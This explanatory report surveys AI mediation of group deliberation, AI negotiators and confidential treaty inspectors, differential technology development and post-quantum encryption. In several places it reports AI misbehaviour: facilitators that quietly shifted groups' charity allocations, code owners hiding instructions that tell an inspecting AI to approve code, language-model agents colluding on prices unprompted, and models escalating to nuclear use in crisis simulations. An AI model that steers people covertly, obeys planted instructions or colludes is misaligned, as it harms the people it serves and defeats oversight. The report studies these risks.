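In larger groups, majority preferences can form a cycle. If three people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method counts indirect wins as well as direct ones and rates each chain of wins by its weakest link. A beats C through B with a strength of five, and C beats A directly with a strength of four, so A ranks above C. A ranks above B by the same five to four, so A wins. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when a language model has written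 32 of them.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), credits this simulated election with most of the system's success.

### The 2024 experiments

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in Britain. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after accounting for their greater length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system beats an experienced diplomat.

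Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the private mediation may matter more than the AI.

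Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system ignored minorities by converting the opinions and statements into numbers that represent their meaning. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the minority had more to object to. People's own views moved slightly the other way, with the majority growing in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

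The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions in 2023, with a group of 200 people that matched the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and the system does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

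### AI facilitators in live discussions

More recent experiments have put ordinary chatbots into live group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real money among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where a total of $7,200 went. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having one, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed that people took part more equally.

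The facilitators also shifted the share going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where this happened. A mediator could therefore steer a group without anyone complaining. Tessler and colleagues had looked for steering by the Habermas Machine and found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction people's views moved. That is some reassurance about their system, but someone who controlled a mediator could still instruct it to push one issue. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the system's predictions of their rankings and letting them correct any mistakes.

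*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help a group find the right answer. The researchers asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some private information, and the members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for another candidate when people seemed to be agreeing too fast.

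All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the AI (32.6%) and in 52 of 92 groups with it (56.5%). Some of this gain may come from more agreement rather than better reasoning, because the AI made groups more likely to be unanimous and only unanimous groups counted as correct. But groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more of the six private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average against 1.7. The AI may have helped with this task and not with the charities because the members wanted the same thing and only lacked information.

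### Participation, equality and deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for democratic procedures to combine participation by many people, an equal say for each, and careful deliberation. A national vote offers participation and equality, but voters need not think carefully about the question. An online forum lets many people debate, but organised groups can dominate it. Fishkin's own deliberative polls give a random sample of people balanced information and time to discuss it, but they are difficult to extend to a large population.

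AI mediation could help most with participation, since a model can quickly read a thousand opinions. But Tessler and colleagues tested groups of only about five. In 2026 they proposed seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge the statements ten at a time, and then merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. The proposal still needs testing. The paper warns that large groups may produce bland statements and that people would struggle to check a summary of so many opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, warns that AI summaries may also underrepresent minorities. It adds that AI models are poor judges of such summaries because their ratings often differ from people's.

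The Habermas Machine gives each person's predicted ranking equal weight, but the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views. It is weakest on deliberation, because participants cannot question one another.

Other systems make different compromises.

| System | What each person contributes | Result | How people can change it |
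|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Votes on short statements | A map of groups with similar opinions, and the statements they share | New votes and statements |
| Generative social choice | A free-form opinion | Several statements, each representing an equal share of the people | A new run with new opinions |
| Habermas Machine | An opinion, rankings and a critique | One statement | Critiques during a set round |
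| Habermolt | An interview with an AI representative | One statement | Edits at any time |

Polis is an online voting tool that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used in 2025. Participants agree or disagree with one another's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then looks for statements that every group supports, roughly by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 20% in another scores 0.18, while one with 60% in both scores 0.36. Polis can handle thousands of people, but it uses only their votes, not their reasons.

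Generative social choice produces several statements, with a mathematical guarantee that they represent people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, the system assigns each statement to 20 people. The guarantee is that no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at least, say, 4 out of 5 while all rating their own assigned statements below 4. In general, with n people and k statements, it protects any group of at least n/k people. A minority of that size whose members agree with each other therefore gets a statement that at least some of them like, whereas the majority could outvote them if the system produced only one. The guarantee holds only if the language model predicts people's ratings correctly and finds the best statements.

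Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, went further by letting AI agents deliberate for people who were absent. On the public Habermolt website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join a discussion without asking the user, write an opinion and rank the proposed group statements. Agents can also propose statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

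The agents' opinions were often alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649), though only 33 opinions followed an interview. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the models' default views. Users could correct an agent at any time and received a weekly email asking them to review its work, but only 8 of 91 ever revised an opinion.

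### Agreement without wisdom or learning

A group can agree on something vague or wrong. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support without settling what the wage should be. Habermolt's winning statements had this weakness, and two AI judges gave them 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When Low and colleagues told a model to write a specific statement, the scores rose to 2.9 and 3.9. The judges disagreed about whether this made the statement less representative. One judged that 26% of users would prefer the specific statement to a plain AI summary, and the other put the figure at 87%.

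Groups of AI agents may also agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) repeated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents that started from the people's own answers. In two comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. When Shao changed the puzzle so that models could not remember the answer, agents in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers. But *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that AI agents predicted expert reviewers' verdicts on papers better after discussing them than by averaging their first ratings. Agreement among AI representatives is therefore a poor sign of accuracy unless someone has tested them on similar questions.

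Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation organised around consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording could hide a disagreement that people need to have. Its designers could reply that the wording is adjustable, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine could highlight disagreements instead. A statement that a group accepts X but is divided over Y might be a good agenda for its next meeting.

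Delegation may also keep people from learning from one another. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and AI models with earlier deliberative polls on the same policy questions. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the AI conversations showed no such effect. Habermolt users need not take part in a conversation at all. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The best argument for delegation is that most people never get to take part in an assembly, so without an AI representative they may have no say at all. But an assembly that met in person and used AI only to draft statements would keep more of the benefit of deliberation for those who do take part.

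### Negotiation between rivals

None of these experiments resembles a negotiation between hostile governments. The participants were volunteers, they had little to lose, and no one had to keep a promise afterwards. The Habermas Machine also relies on people writing what they think, but a diplomat's opening position is often a bluff. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues listed negotiation among states as a speculative use, and suggested that AI might handle only the first phase.

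The table separates what people have tested from what they have only proposed.

| Purpose | Built and tested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | AI agents that bargain with each other in simulations | A confidential AI mediator between governments |
| Inspecting software | A prototype that answers narrow questions about private code | Inspection of a rival's AI or military systems |
| Using several parties' secrets | A proof of concept on three tasks | Joint monitoring by governments that distrust each other |
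| Checking treaties | Nothing comparable | AI arms inspectors, and an AI system for the germ weapons convention |

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using AI to process each side's private information in confidence and find deals that people would miss. The nuclear test-ban talks, for example, stalled with the Americans asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets offering three. Suppose the Americans would have settled for four and the Soviets would have accepted five. A mediator who knew both limits could have proposed four or five.

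But each side could get a better deal by exaggerating its limit to the mediator. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite modeled a self-interested buyer and seller who are not sure that a deal is possible. They proved that, because of this incentive to exaggerate, no procedure can get the two to complete every worthwhile deal unless an outsider pays a subsidy. A faster mediator could compare many more proposals, but the same result would apply.

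The evidence on AI negotiators comes mostly from simulations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning affected the results, as they do among people. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that agents did better under a structured procedure than in free conversation, but that results can change with the model and the set-up. At Harvard, the Belfer Center's MOVE 37 project aims to build prototypes for diplomats, according to Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*.

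Forethought also sees dangers in tools that make commitments binding. A government could use one to make a threat more credible and extort concessions, or a small group could use one to hold on to power. People might also bind themselves to a choice before they understand it well enough.

### Inspectors that keep secrets

A simple instrument can sometimes serve as the yes-or-no inspector that Coe and Vaynman's model calls for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how inspectors under the INF Treaty used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. Such an instrument can check only one thing about one object. AI could extend yes-or-no inspection to documents and computer code, which have to be understood before they can be checked.

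*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposed using an AI model as the trusted third party. The model would read both sides' secrets, give one of a few permitted answers and keep no memory of the secrets. It would run in secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The hardware can also sign a certificate showing which program it is running.

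*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype built at ARIA, a British government research agency. One AI system asks questions about private code, and a second reads the code and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so with a limit of 40 questions, the answers can reveal at most 80 bits. The prototype also keeps a signed record of everything the second system reads.

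Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The main questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" to both questions every time. With the right paper, 5 of the 42 answers were not the expected "yes", but these also seemed correct on inspection. The system was less consistent on matters of judgment, such as whether the code was complete, where 18 of 63 answers changed between the two runs on the same code.

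The prototype falls well short of what rival states would need. Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware and sent material from the code to an outside company's model, because models small enough to run inside the hardware were less capable. The code's owner can also hide instructions in the files that tell the AI to approve the code. Rowstron relies on the signed record to expose this later, which may be enough for two companies with a contract but is weaker between governments that no court can compel.

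A cap of 80 bits protects a large secret better than a small one. It would keep an inspector from copying an AI model or a long program. But the Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so 29 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any single square kilometre. An inspector allowed 40 freely chosen questions could learn where a hidden command post was. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on which questions to allow, as well as how many.

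*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes another prototype, which works with secrets from several parties. A model inside secure hardware can still reveal secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained theirs not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites answers that give it away in other words. The system could answer questions about a private document, find what several private lists had in common, and search a private database, with very little leakage. Purely cryptographic methods need no special hardware but can take hundreds of seconds to produce each word or part of a word.

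Confidential testing of AI models themselves is also at an early stage. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), researchers have tested a small language model while keeping both the model and the test secret, but the method is still too inefficient for the most advanced systems.

All these inspectors see only what the owner gives them, so a government could submit harmless code and run something else. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a certificate that would let outsiders check that the inspected code matches the finished program. This is only a partial remedy, because the certificate would not reveal a second program in an undeclared building, a limit that nuclear inspectors also met in Iraq.

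Rivals would also have to trust the same equipment. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the hardware's maker, such as Intel or Nvidia, both American companies. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed in decades of arms talks on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared the other's spies would tamper with it.

A neutral AI inspector would also be unusual in a treaty between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 31 agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. Agreements among many states used an international body nearly half the time, so an AI inspector might fit more easily into those.

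The most prominent government proposal came in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members collect and compare information, but could not create inspections they have not agreed to.

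## Making protective tools arrive before the dangers

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. For example, an AI treaty inspector that is ready in 2035 will be no help against a weapon built in 2030. Supporters of this approach think people have more control over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive at all.

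### From vaccines to judgment tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), doubted that governments could fully ban a technology that was worth a lot of money and needed no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for a machine that could copy itself in the wild. Bostrom therefore recommended getting protective technologies before dangerous ones, for example by promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying germ weapons.

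Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, as coded locks did for nuclear weapons.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying its source, as vaccines do.
- Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

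Solar power shows how early support can build on itself. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time total production doubles. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by almost 90%, and a subsidy that brings the first few doublings forward also brings forward the rest. Solar power came long after coal had begun to change the climate, but Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread.

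Tools for better judgment fit this approach less well. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and people can easily tell whether it works. He expects less from general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. A vaccine protects the person who receives it, but a forecast prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and an attacker can use it too.

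Even for weapons, people disagree about what counts as protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country but may also let it strike first without fear of retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other technologies. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call such work protective, and that opinions shift with whichever danger worries people most. He recommends that independent reviewers regularly reassess whether a project makes people safer.

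### Four ways to speed up a tool

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, applies the idea to particular uses of AI and suggests four ways to make a useful tool available sooner.

The first is to supply data and tests. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where developers can score the results automatically. Someone could collect records of past blunders for AI that helps officials avoid new ones, or write a test that scores the deals AI negotiators make. To train AI forecasters, developers could take language models whose training data ends at a certain date, ask them about later events and score the answers immediately. Researchers would have to make sure that no later information had leaked into the training data. Data on diplomatic bargaining is harder to get because governments keep most of their records secret.

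Developers can also improve the software around a model, known as scaffolding, or train a finished model further for one task. The next general model may make this work obsolete. Forethought still thinks this work is worthwhile if the temporary advantage comes at a critical time, or if the improved tool produces data that helps build its successor.

The third is computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, progress on each application will depend increasingly on how much computing power its developers can get. Forethought wants company leaders and governments to decide in advance which protective uses should get it first. This is probably the hardest of the four to influence from outside, because the companies can sell the same computing power to customers.

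The last is to remove barriers that have little to do with AI. A tool may need a better interface, a trusted name or stronger privacy protection before anyone will use it. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for understanding events, adds that a tool must benefit a particular person or group inside an organisation, because someone has to risk their reputation to get it adopted. Nobody took that risk for the American intelligence agencies' prediction market.

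A funder can do much of this without anyone's permission. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising and funding a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Sandberg counts this as an advantage over attempts to hold a technology back, which a single developer can defeat. But having many independent funders also makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project that looks protective. If 20 funders each have a 5% chance of mistakenly funding such a project, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

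### A toy timeline

This invented example compares building a tool sooner with getting institutions to adopt it sooner. Suppose a danger arrives in month 18. A tool that could control it will be ready in month 20, and institutions will then take 12 months to adopt it. The last column assumes instead that the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between months 6 and 42.

| Change | Tool ready | Tool in use | If the danger comes in month 18 | Chance that the tool comes first if the date is unknown |
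|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 20 | Month 32 | 14 months late | 28% |
| Build it 4 months sooner | Month 16 | Month 28 | 10 months late | 39% |
| Adopt it instantly | Month 20 | Month 20 | 2 months late | 61% |
| Both | Month 16 | Month 16 | 2 months early | 72% |

If the date is fixed, neither change is enough alone, and the four months saved in building matter only if adoption is also fast. Each month that developers or users save when the date is unknown raises the chance of being in time by 1/36, or about 3 percentage points.

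Adoption matters more in this example only because there is more time to save. But twelve months may be optimistic for a government. The intelligence agencies ran their prediction market for ten years without making it part of their ordinary work. Before a tool is ready, an office that wants to use it could decide who will own it, what data it can access and which decisions it will inform.

### What people have designed and built

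Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (February 2026) describes possible tools, from software that traces where a claim came from to assistants that warn people before they do something they may regret. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* covers tools to help groups work together. The table lists the proposals closest to the work of governments.

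| Proposed tool | What it would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on demand | Turn a vague question into several precise ones and estimate the probability of each | Poor accuracy on new kinds of question, where past cases help least |
| Automated scenario planning | Simulate a situation hundreds of times and show which choices changed the outcome | Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until 2030 |
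| Analysis of public information | Suggest why a government or company did something, with evidence for each explanation | Important facts are often secret, and guesses can sound certain |
| Fast facilitation | Interview between 3 and 300 people separately and draft a decision they can accept | Users who lie or try to trick the AI |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain through a neutral mediator | Weak security, and delegates that flatter the people they represent |
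| Cheap arbitration | Investigate and settle disputes over contracts | Proving that the AI is neutral, and getting courts to accept its rulings |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that each side keeps a deal without revealing its secrets | Equipment that both sides can trust |

In the proposal for scenario planning, AI systems play the governments and companies involved, and another AI acts as referee, deciding what happens after each move. A separate program then looks for patterns across all the runs. If the referee overstates how often sanctions work, for example, every run will contain the same error, and more runs will not reveal it.

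Forethought judges that fast facilitation is the easiest of its coordination tools to build and confidential monitoring is the hardest. Hostile governments need confidential monitoring most, so they will wait longest for the tool they need.

Private companies already sell forecasts, and Forethought names Chord as an existing facilitation service. Charities have supported some of the less profitable ideas. The Future of Life Foundation, an American non-profit that helps start new organisations, ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building tools for reasoning and coordination. Forethought reports that several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support. In 2025 Forethought suggested that around 30% of the people working to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes should make AI tools a focus.

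### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

General AI models are improving so quickly that work to specialise a model for one use may soon be worthless. Forecasting gives a rough idea of how much time such work can save. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasters, so a developer who stopped today would lose the lead by the middle of next year. In the toy timeline, a six-month lead would decide the outcome if adoption were instant but make no difference if adoption took a year. Even with better models, people still have to train officials, negotiate access to secret data and persuade a court to accept an AI's ruling.

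Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that much specialised work will quickly become obsolete, as older translation software did when deep learning arrived. It recommends good datasets over software written for one model, because the next model can use the same data. Work that depends on people or on biological experiments should also keep its value longer, since AI will be slower to automate it.

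Companies might also build the tools without any help, in which case a charity that pays for them may only shift the companies' money elsewhere. Forethought thinks that outside money might speed up the most profitable uses by just weeks or a few months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. On this argument, a funder should leave ordinary forecasting to start-ups and pay for tools with few customers, such as an inspection system that two rival governments could both trust. But tools with few customers may also have few users.

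Some people worry that this work could speed up AI as a whole, and with it the dangers. Forethought thinks negotiation tools would have very little effect on the pace of AI, because they are far from the main research. They might attract investment, which would speed AI up, or draw talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Automated safety research is a harder case, since methods for automating one kind of research may help to automate another. Forethought proposes comparing the benefit of having the tool sooner with that of having more time to prepare if AI arrived later. Nobody can measure either benefit precisely, so people who disagree about how dangerous fast progress is will probably disagree about these projects too.

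### Misuse by attackers and small groups

A good forecast can help someone plan a coup as well as prevent one. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest governments and companies will have the best forecasts, and could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Tools for making secret deals could help companies fix prices, criminals organise, or AI developers cooperate against the public.

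Price-fixing may not require a plan. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents soon charged prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

Forethought replies that the rest of society can use the same tools to organise against such groups, and that wide access makes it harder for anyone to profit from private information. This is more convincing for forecasting than for secret bargaining. If everyone can see the same forecast, the plotter's advantage shrinks, but the victims of a secret agreement do not know they need to respond. Forethought admits the problem is difficult because a system that exposes private plans could also let a government spy on its citizens. It favours developing only some versions of these tools and says it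 is not yet sure which.

Arms control has a similar problem. AI that finds patterns in satellite pictures and public records could show whether a rival was secretly building missiles, which could make an agreement possible without inspectors. But if it also showed where the missiles were, the watching state might learn so much that it would no longer keep the agreement, as in Coe and Vaynman's model.

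### Language models in crisis simulations

AI advisers might also make leaders more aggressive. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having copies of each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The copies chose among 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and each model went through three scenarios ten times. All five tended to escalate, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and several built up their weapons. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training.

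Newer models were no more peaceful in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

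At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and losing sides at most reduced the violence. Threats more often made the opponent escalate than back down. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive under a deadline, which leaders in real crises often face.

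Neither study compared the models with people playing the same game, and a game about a crisis may encourage anyone to escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The players were 214 national security experts, working in teams, and language models that simulated such teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' overall but differed on particular actions, and how violent the models' choices were depended on the model and its instructions. The simulated players also agreed with one another too easily. Describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

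These experiments are a good reason not to let current models choose military actions. They are weaker evidence about the effects of AI advice, because none of them measured what a leader does after consulting an AI. A leader might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might use it to justify what they already wanted to do. An institution could reduce the danger by using AI only to check facts and list alternatives, with a separate system to generate arguments for waiting. This rule would be hard to keep under pressure, because an official who asks whether a warning is real will soon want to know what to do about it.

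### Advice that is hard to check

An adviser can be wrong or subtly biased without its users noticing, as when AI facilitators shifted how groups divided money among charities.

Forethought wants developers to publish each tool's strengths and weaknesses, and to have the tools warn users when a question falls in a weak area. It also proposes standard tests for bias, flattery and manipulation, so that buyers can compare models. An institution could run a tool beside its normal process for a year, without acting on the tool's advice, and then compare their results. This would work for questions that someone can later score. For a plan to prevent a war in 2040, people could only test the system on past crises, which may be in its training data, and on questions that can be scored sooner, which may need different skills.

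The checks also take time. A year of testing would take longer than the four months that faster development saved in the toy timeline, so a tool that arrived just before the danger would have to be used untested. Starting trials with weaker versions would avoid some of this delay, because staff could learn how the tool fails while its developers were still improving it.

### Encryption against quantum computers

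Sandberg calls encryption that can withstand a quantum computer "one clear example" of developing protection before the danger arrives. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small things to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines can. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough one could factor huge numbers and so break RSA, a widely used kind of encryption. No one has yet been able to build one that large.

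The danger has come closer since then, at least in theory. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. The estimate had fallen to 20 million by 2019, and Google's researchers lowered it to under a million in 2025.

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements for encryption that quantum computers could break, and to try to break one another's designs. It finalised the first three standards in 2024, as the security firm Encryption Consulting notes. Only two of the four dates used to compare technologies exist so far. The warning came in 1994, and the first binding rule came in 2022, when the US government told its agencies to list the encryption they would have to replace.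 Quantum computers cannot yet break that encryption, so there is no date for a usable capability or for evidence that the rule works.

Protection may still be too late for some secrets, because spies can copy encrypted files now and read them once a quantum computer exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a simple inequality. If a secret must last x years, the change to new encryption takes y years, and a quantum computer is z years away, then some secrets are at risk whenever

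x + y > z.

For example, with x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, a file encrypted just before the change is complete must stay secret until year 15, but a spy could read it from year 12.

Federal agencies in the US are not ready to use the standards. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that none of the 24 agencies it examined had completed all the basic preparations, such as listing their vulnerable systems and estimating the cost of replacing them. They lacked experts, procedures and plans for testing. GAO reports that most industry experts expect a quantum computer able to break current encryption, possibly as soon as the 2030s.

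Deadlines are now speeding up the move to post-quantum encryption. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031 as the date for federal agencies to finish, while Johnson (2026) describes an accelerated deadline of 2030. In October NIST published advice on planning the work, which *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) links to a recent executive order by President Trump. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029 (*Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*). One agency has begun running the new encryption on its staff's identity cards, which suggests that some old equipment can handle it.

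The new designs may also have flaws. In 2022 two researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. More recently Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with an AI model called Mythos Preview, had found an attack that halves the effective key size of another candidate, HAWK. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, would reduce the attacker's work by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Neither design was among the finished standards, so the competition exposed these weaknesses before governments depended on them.

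This is good evidence that people can develop a protective technology decades before the danger arrives, but weaker evidence that they can do the same with judgment tools. Cryptographers learned from Shor's mathematics exactly what to defend against, and they could test a new design by attacking it. Banks, armies and software companies all wanted the result, and most users will never have to decide anything, because the new encryption will arrive in a software update. Rival governments, by contrast, would have to choose to use an AI mediator.

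## Slowing the dangerous capability to gain time

Institutions can also gain time by delaying a dangerous capability instead of speeding up protection, as biologists did in 1974 when they put off some gene-splicing experiments. But a slower pace is not always safer, because a delay also prolongs any danger that people already live with.

### State risk and transition risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two ways technology can endanger civilisation. State risk accumulates as long as people stay at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology and doesn't depend on how long people then stay at that level. Nuclear weapons pose mainly a state risk, because nuclear war could break out in any year that they exist. An experiment that might release a new virus poses a transition risk.

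Suppose a stage of technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99^20), but under 10% if people pass through the stage in 10. Staying in that stage forever would make a catastrophe practically certain. This argument for speed works only if a safer stage lies ahead. If the annual risk never fell towards zero, a catastrophe would eventually happen at any speed.

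Transition risk need not depend on speed. If people are going to run ten experiments, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 18% whether they take ten years or twenty. They could lower it only by running fewer experiments.

Haste can also make each step more dangerous, for example by leaving developers less time for tests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk at speed v is proportional to v^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly risk depends on speed. But moving faster also means spending less time at each stage, so the accumulated risk at each stage is proportional to v^(ζ − 1). The table shows the effect of changing the speed from a baseline of 1% risk a year for 20 years.

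| How yearly risk depends on speed | Half speed (40 years) | Original speed (20 years) | Double speed (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 33% | 18% | 9.6% |
| In proportion to speed (ζ = 1) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| In proportion to speed squared (ζ = 2) | 9.6% | 18% | 33% |

Slowing down is safer when ζ is above 1. Nobody has measured ζ for AI or biotechnology, and people who disagree about the right pace probably disagree about this number too. A complete halt would prevent further transition risk, but the state risk from existing technology would continue.

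### Whether wealth buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. A rich society gives up little when it spends an extra dollar on safety instead of consumption, and it has a more comfortable future to protect. In their model, a government can restrict risky technologies, which reduces consumption. The risk of catastrophe first rises as technology advances, then falls as the government gives up more consumption for safety. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries grew richer.

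Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra dollar is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, so with γ = 1.5, doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65%. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. A simulation with γ = 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year gives a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs for clarity, so these figures are not forecasts.

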